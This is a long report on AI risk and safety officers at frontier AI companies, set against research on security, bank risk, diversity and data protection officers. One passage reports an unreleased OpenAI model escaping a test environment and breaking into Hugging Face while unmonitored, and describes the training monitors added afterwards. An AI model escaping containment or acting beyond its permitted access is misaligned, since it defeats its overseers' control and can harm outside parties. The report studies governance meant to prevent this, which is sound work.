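The study is better evidence about legal requirements than about CROs whom banks choose to appoint. Banks that created the post only when the law forced them to were probably among the least likely to give the officer real power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer that explanation, and also suggest that some banks may have discovered they were taking too much risk and others too little, so the average did not change.

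Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that a risk committee can be valuable to shareholders even if it does not reduce risk. A bank that understands its risks better may reasonably decide to take more of them. This is a fair defence of committees, but it makes them hard to judge, because either a fall or a rise in risk would count as success.

Individual cases are mixed. JPMorgan had a CRO and a board risk committee in 2012 when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Before the crisis, it also had the fifth-highest risk management index among Ellul and Yerramilli's 72 banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments, had no CRO for much of 2022, according to Banking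 Dive. The vacancy may have let the risk grow, or inattention to risk may explain both the vacancy and the losses.

### Officers for diversity and sustainability

Research on diversity officers compares naming a responsible person with taking other measures, which the studies of banks and breaches do not do. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American private-sector workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They compared diversity training, ratings of managers' performance on diversity, mentoring and networking programmes, and arrangements that made particular people responsible, such as diversity staff, committees and written plans with goals.

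Among diversity programmes, making people responsible for the results produced the broadest increases in the proportions of white women, black women and black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and performance ratings had the least. The other programmes also worked better in workplaces where somebody had this responsibility.

This result is nearly the opposite of licensing, even though Dobbin worked on both studies. The difference may come from how easily others can check the outcome. A diversity officer can count how many women each department promoted and ask its head to explain the number, so managers expect questions. A CRO has no such simple count, and managers can believe somebody else is dealing with the problem. Employers who appointed diversity staff may also have been more committed to diversity to begin with, although following the same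 workplaces over time removes part of that difference.

The evidence on chief sustainability officers, who oversee a company's environmental and social policies, is favourable but weaker. *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (ir)responsibility* (Fu, Tang and Chen, 2020) studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. Companies with such an officer in the top management team scored higher on socially responsible conduct and lower on irresponsible conduct, and the effect on irresponsible conduct was larger. Such measures usually depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, and writing better reports is part of a sustainability officer's job, so a company's score could improve faster than its conduct.

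### The legal protection of data protection officers

European law protects the officer more than any of these arrangements do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection officer at public authorities and at organisations whose main activities involve monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

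The organisation must give the officer the resources to do the job and involve them early in any matter concerning personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

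A data protection officer may hold another job in the organisation only if the two do not conflict. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a conflict exists when the other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By that test, a CIO could rarely hold the post, and a CISO who chooses which data to collect for security monitoring might not be able to either.

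The protection against dismissal only covers dismissal for doing the job, so an employer can still remove an officer who does it badly. Member states may add stronger protection. Germany, for example, allows dismissal only for a serious reason. The Court of Justice accepted the German rule in 2022, provided that it does not keep an unsuitable officer in place.

The GDPR also gives data protection officers no veto. They can advise against a project and record that advice, but managers can still go ahead. Their position is stronger than that of most CISOs because the company cannot lawfully punish them for their advice. Like New York's cybersecurity regulation, the GDPR makes organisations report breaches, so it would be a poor natural experiment for testing whether the officers reduce risk.

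EU bank regulators protect risk officers in a similar way. A bank's head of risk management must be able to go directly to the directors who supervise its managers, and the bank cannot remove that person without those directors' approval.

### Features that recur

Direct access to the board has the most support of any feature across these roles. Banks whose CRO reported to the board did better in the crisis, and European law gives data protection officers a comparable reporting line to top management. Steinbart and colleagues found that organisations uncover more of their own weaknesses when the CISO is independent of IT, which is consistent with this. The banking evidence also indicates that the directors who receive the reports need to be active and know the subject.

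Studies also repeatedly link the officer's standing among other executives to better outcomes, though the evidence is weaker. High pay relative to other executives was associated with better loans, higher bank profits and, in Kwon's study, fewer breaches. All of these results could arise because companies that cared more about the problem also paid the officer more.

The job title alone has the weakest record. In banks, it was associated with more derivatives, and the law that required the post had no clear effect on risk. Results were better in studies of diversity and sustainability, where outsiders can more easily count what the officer is responsible for or the outcome depends on what companies report. Protection from dismissal has the least evidence, because lawmakers have granted it to whole categories of officer at once, leaving few comparable organisations whose officers lack it.

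## What AI risk and safety officers exist, and what powers do they hold?

Few AI companies have anyone comparable to a bank's chief risk officer. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive. OpenAI has a head of safety, but the chief executive and a board committee hold the power to stop a release. Google DeepMind and Meta leave such decisions to councils or senior managers. These arrangements come mostly from policies that the companies write and can change themselves. There is little public evidence of AI safety officers (named people responsible for the risks of a company's models) using their powers.

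### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, dates the post to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sets out how the company judges whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and how it tries to prevent that. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current on 2 December.

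Under that version, Anthropic makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and receives staff reports of possible violations. The officer must also ensure that the work gets enough resources, but the policy doesn't specify a budget or number of staff, or name the officer's superior.

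The officer's main power comes from the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Company specialists assess the models and draft each report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

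When the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the two of them cannot decide alone, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a model that is good at hacking adds little danger because a rival already sells an equally capable one. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument for almost any release.

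A joint decision seems to give the officer a veto, but the policy's governance section doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints the officer and can remove them. If the chief executive can do so alone, they can get around a veto by replacing the officer.

The choice of officer may matter more than the wording of the role. In 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A chief executive would find it much harder to push aside a co-founder than a hired manager, but a chief science officer has a large stake in the models that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge. Anthropic also advertised at the time for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams, so part of the daily job may fall to someone less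 senior.

The officer now has more discretion and fewer fixed rules. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its firm commitments to delay now depend on what competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic must match them before going ahead. In other cases, it promises only to seriously consider a delay.

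Anthropic has since used that discretion. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. The pause shows that the company can hold back a product, but not how much the officer influenced the decision.

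Staff can report a suspected violation to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and prompt notice of any that proves justified and involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports, and to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. This review could confirm that the officer approved a risk report, but not whether the decision was right.

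The company has looked for its own lapses and published some of them. In an account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) listed four minor ones, including tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case and concluded that it needed a better way to track compliance.

Fewer employees can now check the officer's work in full. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share the complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance. The others receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Meanwhile, an April 2026 revision allows the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

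### OpenAI's committees and its head of preparedness

OpenAI divides the job among several people and groups. Its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk, and the group cannot veto that decision.

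The stronger check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created it in May 2024 and a few months later made it independent of management, with authority to delay releases. When the company reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general to keep the committee under the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee can require extra protections or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

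This is the most explicit power to stop a release at any of these companies, and directors hold it rather than an employee. But the directors rely on employees for information. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee in 2025, declined that year to say publicly whether it had ever halted a release.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee a director who knows the subject and is willing to criticise the industry publicly.

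OpenAI's head of preparedness was supposed to lead the assessment of catastrophic risks, but few people have held the post for long. Aleksander Madry, the first, moved to other work in July 2024, less than a year after starting. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. By August, according to the Financial Times, it was no longer certain that the company would have a separate preparedness team.

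### The July 2026 change at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, an executive who also leads research, and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after the change. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

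Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021, succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, and held the post for about two years. Two days before Stan's article, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July, which may be the same departure. OpenAI was then preparing to go public, and several of its former staff had already moved to Anthropic.

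Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The practical argument for doing so is that safety staff need to test models during training, and an executive in charge of both groups can order researchers to change course without negotiating with another department. But that executive must also consider how much a delay would set back the research, much as a CIO considers the disruption when a CISO asks to take a system offline.

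A dispute about the preparedness team followed in August. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) initially reported, citing a Financial Times article, that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

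In both accounts, specialists are in charge of each subject, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of preparedness, and it omits the word "interim" from Jain's title. If the specialists all report to Jain, one person can still see all the risks together, but Jain is a level below Glaese and probably two below the chief research officer.

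These changes came just after one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

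On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It had already paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for good results) for about two weeks on models meant for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. The company's leaders made these decisions after an incident, and there is no public sign that a safety officer ordered a pause before it.

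The announcement also included the closest thing OpenAI has published to a safety budget. New software monitors everything the company's most capable models produce during reinforcement learning and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. An overhead of 20% normally means 20 units of extra computing for every 100 units of useful work, which is one-sixth of the total, rather than the "fifth of the machine" that Constantin describes. The figure covers monitoring alone, so it does not show how many people or how much money the head of safety controls.

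OpenAI has had trouble keeping a similar commitment before. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team within a year. The new monitoring may last longer than that promise to a separate team because it is part of the training process, so OpenAI would have to decide explicitly to drop it.

In September OpenAI classified its new model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, which requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured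 safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported in October that David Robinson, who led the safety team's work on public transparency, had resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. His resignation could have many causes, but OpenAI lost both him and its head of safety systems between July and October.

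### Other companies

Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve its plans for handling dangerous capabilities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council that year, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another council, which reviews research and products. A council is harder to dismiss than a person, but it is also harder to hold any one member responsible for its decisions.

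Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company should stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if it cannot reduce the risk enough, and should not release a model that would significantly help bring one about. Senior decision-makers make these judgements, but the framework does not name a specific post. The same year, Meta created the post of chief AI officer for Alexandr Wang, who was to lead its new laboratory for building more capable AI.

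In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI promises to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. The framework also allows the company to shut a system down temporarily if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but it doesn't establish that a risk owner can order the shutdown. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, whose office sets rules for how the company builds and sells AI. Her job covers a wide range of harms, including unfair treatment of customers, and is closer to a compliance post than to the role at Anthropic.

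| Company | Post or body responsible for model risk | Reports to | Who can stop a release | Link to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not published in the policy | Chief executive and officer together; board and Trust in some cases | Risk reports and quarterly updates on complaints |
| OpenAI | Head of safety, with leads for each risk | Vice president of research and safety | Chief executive; board's Safety and Security Committee | Committee can demand reports |
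| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | Not published in the framework | The relevant council | Not published in the framework |
| Meta | No named post | Not applicable | Senior decision-makers | Not published in the framework |
| xAI | Risk owners for particular dangers | Not published in the framework | Company, with no post named | Not published in the framework |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from 2025 documents. None of the companies' policies gives a budget for the person or body responsible, so outsiders cannot compare the posts by budget, as researchers have tried to do with CISOs.

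### Outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations examining the company's models, protections and monitoring. The arrangement includes discussions with employees, a procedure for settling disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods that limit how soon an assessor can move to a related job.

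Anthropic has made a similar commitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes embedded evaluators with employee-like access and proposes that the law require them. The essay also proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. None of the five proposals is about appointing or protecting an officer inside the company.

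Embedded assessors do some of an internal auditor's work, but they can leave without losing their main employer, which should make them franker. They have no authority to stop a release, so their influence depends on whether the company's leaders, its directors or the public act on their findings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, lists protections at each stage from research to public release, such as isolated test environments and close monitoring of models that staff use. Unlike an outsider reading the list, an embedded assessor could test whether these protections work.

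### What the law and the European code require

European rules come closest to requiring an officer. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not require them to appoint an officer. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

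That chapter asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale from the most capable models, at every level of the organisation. It describes a structure that counts as sufficient:

- a board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages the risk
- executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates
- at least one other executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors this work
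- someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the system works

The executive who monitors the risk must not also be responsible for activities that create it, such as research and product development. Under this structure, after the July change at OpenAI, Glaese could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors them. Anthropic would break the same rule if its monitoring executive were a chief science officer who also ran research.

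Neither arrangement necessarily breaks the code. Whatever the job titles suggest, a company can assign monitoring to someone else in its senior management. It can also try to persuade the European Commission that a different structure is adequate, though this would be harder if it gave both tasks to one person.

Under the code, companies should also give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, though it sets no amounts. Those people should have enough independence to make unbiased assessments, and companies should not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. These protections are weaker than those the GDPR gives data protection officers.

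California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects people who do risk work but does not require companies to appoint a risk officer. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must include the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but a company could meet this requirement by describing a committee.

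SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors and officers at least every quarter. A company could still remove an officer from the role for slowing down a product, as long as it was not punishing a protected report.

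New York came closer to requiring a named person. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, told developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and the rewrite seems to have removed that requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It relies on the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees who report problems.

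Illinois adopted a different check in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can ask who approved each release and whether that person followed the company's own framework. The answers would give boards and regulators better evidence than a job title, but only after the release decision has been made.

None of the three state laws appears to require a named officer with the power to delay a release. This is a little surprising, because GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks helped form the basis of the California, New York and European rules, and Anthropic's framework included an officer from the start. Lawmakers kept the published framework but mostly left out the officer. New York's cybersecurity regulation, however, does require a named CISO.

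### Chief AI officers

The most common AI title, chief AI officer, has little to do with safety. In an ordinary company, this officer usually chooses AI tools, persuades departments to use them and looks for savings or new products. The company judges the officer by whether more people use AI and whether it pays off. Some chief AI officers also chair a committee that reviews risky uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but these reviews cover the risks of using another company's model, which rarely include catastrophe.

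In March 2024, the White House budget office gave federal agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would coordinate their use of AI and be responsible for both encouraging innovation and managing the risks. Many agencies chose their existing CIO or head of data. The Trump administration kept the post when it replaced those instructions in April 2025, but described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

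The officers still have duties over risk. An agency that uses AI as a main basis for important decisions about people, such as whether they receive a benefit, must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It must stop using any system that does not meet the minimum standards. The chief AI officer, who is also instructed to spread the use of AI, can waive one or more of those standards for a particular use, but must record the reasons and report the waiver to the budget office.

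## Which findings apply to AI risk and safety officers?

Findings about CISOs' independence and access to the board apply best to AI safety officers, and findings about their pay apply least well. These are inferences, because nobody has compared AI companies that have such an officer with companies that don't, and there are too few companies for an ordinary comparison. The closest thing to direct evidence is interviews with technology company staff who do related work, who describe many of the same problems as CISOs.

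### Where the comparison breaks down

A CISO mostly defends the company against outsiders. Colleagues may resent the cost, but hardly any want the intruders to succeed. An AI safety officer may have to argue that the company's main product is the danger, after colleagues have spent months building it. CROs are closer to this position, because a bank's risks come from the same loans and trades that earn its profits. Where the evidence on CISOs and CROs differs, the CRO evidence is usually the better guide.

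The harm also falls on different people. A breach costs the company money, which gives it a reason to listen to its CISO. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital or make a weapon, most of the loss falls on people with no connection to the company. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would pass some of that loss back, but a company that considers only its own losses has less reason to listen to a safety officer than to a CISO.

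CISOs can also draw on decades of practice, while methods for judging AI models are still new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether one such method, the safety case, suits a technology that changes so fast. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that the people who build a model often run the tests on it, and that nobody can test for every dangerous ability. Two competent officers could therefore disagree about the same results, and a board would struggle to tell a careful officer from an obstructive one.

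The worst harms from AI may also be rare and very large. Bank shares trade every day, so researchers can estimate a bank's tail risk without waiting for it to collapse. They have no similar daily measure of the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe.

### What staff inside technology companies report

An early study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), found that staff responsible for AI ethics had to rely on persuasion because they could not order changes. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at large technology and consulting companies. Colleagues of the ethics staff were usually friendly until the advice threatened a launch date. One former engineer said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

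Product managers controlled the time and money. Companies rewarded staff for improving figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to express their results in comparable numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on to persuade colleagues, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

Some interviewees coped by changing their vocabulary. One rarely mentioned fairness or ethics to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach works for faults that also make the product worse, but not when the safest course is not to release it. Another interviewee, a director outside the ethics team, said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that such issues rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

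Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have been unable to talk. The interviews also mostly predate the frameworks that AI companies now publish on catastrophic risk.

Later research describes progress but also the same obstacle. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier ones, companies typically tested a model for unfair results only when a motivated employee pushed for it or after a public scandal. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated posts and routine tests, and some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies mention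 that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams lack staff, specialist posts are often insecure, and product teams set timetables that leave time only for superficial tests. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

The figure of 120 reflects how often researchers hear this complaint, not how many companies it applies to. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Like CISOs, the interviewees also have reason to feel undervalued. Still, the complaint has persisted for six years while the posts have become more common, which suggests that creating a post does not by itself make the work a priority.

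One finding in the review resembles symbolic adoption. In studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Even so, staff in many studies said the threat of regulation was one of their best arguments for getting resources.

Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and transparency. An officer responsible for catastrophic risk may have higher standing at a company whose leaders warn publicly about catastrophe, but may also ask for longer delays to more valuable products.

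### Independence, seniority and access to the board

Moderate evidence supports making the officer independent of the function they check. Organisations uncovered more of their own weaknesses when the CISO reported outside IT, and banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns during the financial crisis. Neither study proves that the reporting line caused the difference. In an AI company, an independent officer would not report to the head of research or products. OpenAI moved away from this in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under an executive who also leads research.

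The case for independence also applies to AI safety officers, and may be stronger for them than for CISOs. A CIO runs systems that attackers might exploit, while a research department builds systems that might themselves be dangerous. But in both jobs, independence means that changes take longer to agree on, because the two sides have different bosses.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggests a division of work that could reduce this problem. A risk department under a CRO would monitor and challenge risk management. He advises against giving this job to technical safety teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for it. Safety researchers could then keep working closely with the models while someone outside research judges whether a model is safe enough.

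The evidence on seniority is weaker. Kwon found fewer breaches at companies with a technology executive in the top team, but chance or company size could explain that. A senior safety officer at an AI company would be one of the few people who decide on a release. Seniority probably matters more in that role than it does for a CISO, because one release decision can determine most of the risk. Ali and colleagues spoke to a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He would have had to tell teams to cancel products, and he thought people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions.

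Seniority can also conflict with independence. The most senior candidates at an AI company are often the people who built its models or own a large part of it, such as the co-founder Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer.

Access to the board has the strongest evidence behind it, mostly from banks. During the financial crisis, much of the benefit of strong risk management seems to have come from board committees with active and experienced directors. Committees that banks created only because the law required them made no clear difference. An AI company could have its risk or safety officer meet directors regularly without the chief executive, and could recruit directors who understand AI risk.

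Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 board crisis as a warning. Directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and most of those directors soon had to resign. Schuett does not argue that better reporting would have changed the outcome, since many details were not public. But directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot easily tell what they are missing.

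One weakness of this comparison is that the bank studies measured share returns, profits and the risk of large losses to shareholders, all of which a board has a duty to care about. A reckless AI release could raise the company's value while harming people who own no shares in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI are partly attempts to solve this problem, but nobody has shown that such bodies restrain a company better than an ordinary board does.

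### Pay, budget and protection from blame

High relative pay went with fewer breaches in Kwon's study and higher profits at banks, though neither result is firm. These findings apply poorly to AI companies because such companies pay senior staff heavily in shares, so the form of a safety officer's pay matters at least as much as the amount. If an officer held $20 million in shares and delaying a release would cut their value by 5%, the delay would cost the officer $1 million, nearly twice the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. A bigger share package would raise the officer's pay relative to colleagues but also make the officer less willing to delay.

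Evidence on security budgets is mixed, largely because organisations buy more protection after an attack. Studies of AI companies face the same problem. OpenAI added costly monitoring after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, so a simple comparison could link safety spending with more incidents.

A safety budget in an AI company would include staff, computing power, and time before a launch, which security budgets rarely measure. Deng and colleagues cite practitioners who said short deadlines stopped them from doing deeper analyses they knew how to do. An officer with a large team and three days to examine a model may have less influence than one with a small team and a month.

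There is almost no evidence on whether protecting executives from blame improves results. AI safety officers may need this protection more than CISOs, who take the blame when something goes wrong, because safety officers are more likely to be blamed when nothing does.

Suppose each model of a certain kind has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident if the company releases it on schedule. An officer who holds back 50 of them until they are safe prevents one incident on average, and the other 49 delays are unnecessary in hindsight. Colleagues see 50 delays and no incidents. If they judge by results alone, they will see the officer as a nuisance, even if the one incident would have done far more harm than all the delays.

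A rule against dismissing AI risk and safety officers would help, but it would not make colleagues listen to them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. In a good safety culture, a junior pilot can legitimately override a senior one when safety requires it. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

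### Borrowing from banks and auditors

Most AI companies have included at least one such feature in their policies, but none has included more than a few. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the feature, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. The median score for governance was 20%.

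| Feature of the framework | Companies scoring above 25% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic | 75% |
| Central team coordinating all AI risk management | NVIDIA | 50% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft | 50% |
| People whose job includes challenging management | OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA | 50% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI, Naver | 90% |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, xAI | 90% |

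These scores rate written policies rather than practice, so a company can score well while ignoring a detailed policy, or badly because its policy is short, even if its habits are good. The study notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. The ratings also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy. SaferAI, which produced them, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scored second on governance. Even so, a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would score 75% for governance, so most of the missing provisions already exist somewhere in the industry.

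Schuett proposes filling the gaps with the "three lines of defence", a model common in banking. In an AI company, the first line would be the research and product managers, who would be responsible for the risks their work creates. The second would be the risk and legal departments, which would support and challenge the first line, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. The third would be internal audit, which would check the other two and report to the board.

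It is unclear from the framework ratings whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the best-known AI post, belongs to the model's first line or its second, because the officer both oversees the policy and approves releases. An officer who approves a release shares responsibility for it and may find it awkward to criticise later, while one who only advises can criticise freely but may have no effect. Banks partly avoid this choice by having the board set a risk limit in advance, which the CRO then enforces. That would be harder for an AI company, because it has no agreed unit for expressing the limit.

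Schuett himself reports the main objections to the three lines model. Managers in the first line may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may be too close to those managers, lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what they choose to show it. Critics also say that the model gives a false sense of security because nobody is really in charge when several people share responsibility. That objection resembles the licensing effect that Pernell and colleagues proposed for banks.

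Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 worldwide survey said that their organisations used it. He did find some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers whose departments had been audited reported a larger fall in risk than other managers did. But this survey measured opinion, as many of the surveys on CISOs do.

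Schuett nevertheless argues that internal audit would help AI companies in particular. Internal auditors tell the board how far to trust the CRO's account of how much risk the company is running. Auditors could also check whether the company's tests are reliable and whether staff follow the safety framework or merely tick its boxes, and they could receive complaints from employees who fear their managers. The argument fits the finding that CISOs with good relations with internal audit work in organisations that discover more of their own problems.

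Schuett also notes that internal audits slow decisions down, that managers can informally take control of the auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, though a company racing its competitors may well disagree.

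Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out which audits would be practical. Audits of the models themselves give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A company releasing at that rate would release about three models a year, so an annual audit of one would leave the others unexamined.

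Audits of governance would cost less and stay valid for longer. Auditors would check who can stop a release, whether warnings reach the board and whether anyone can bypass the process, which would reveal an officer's real powers. However, a company could have excellent procedures and still misjudge a model.

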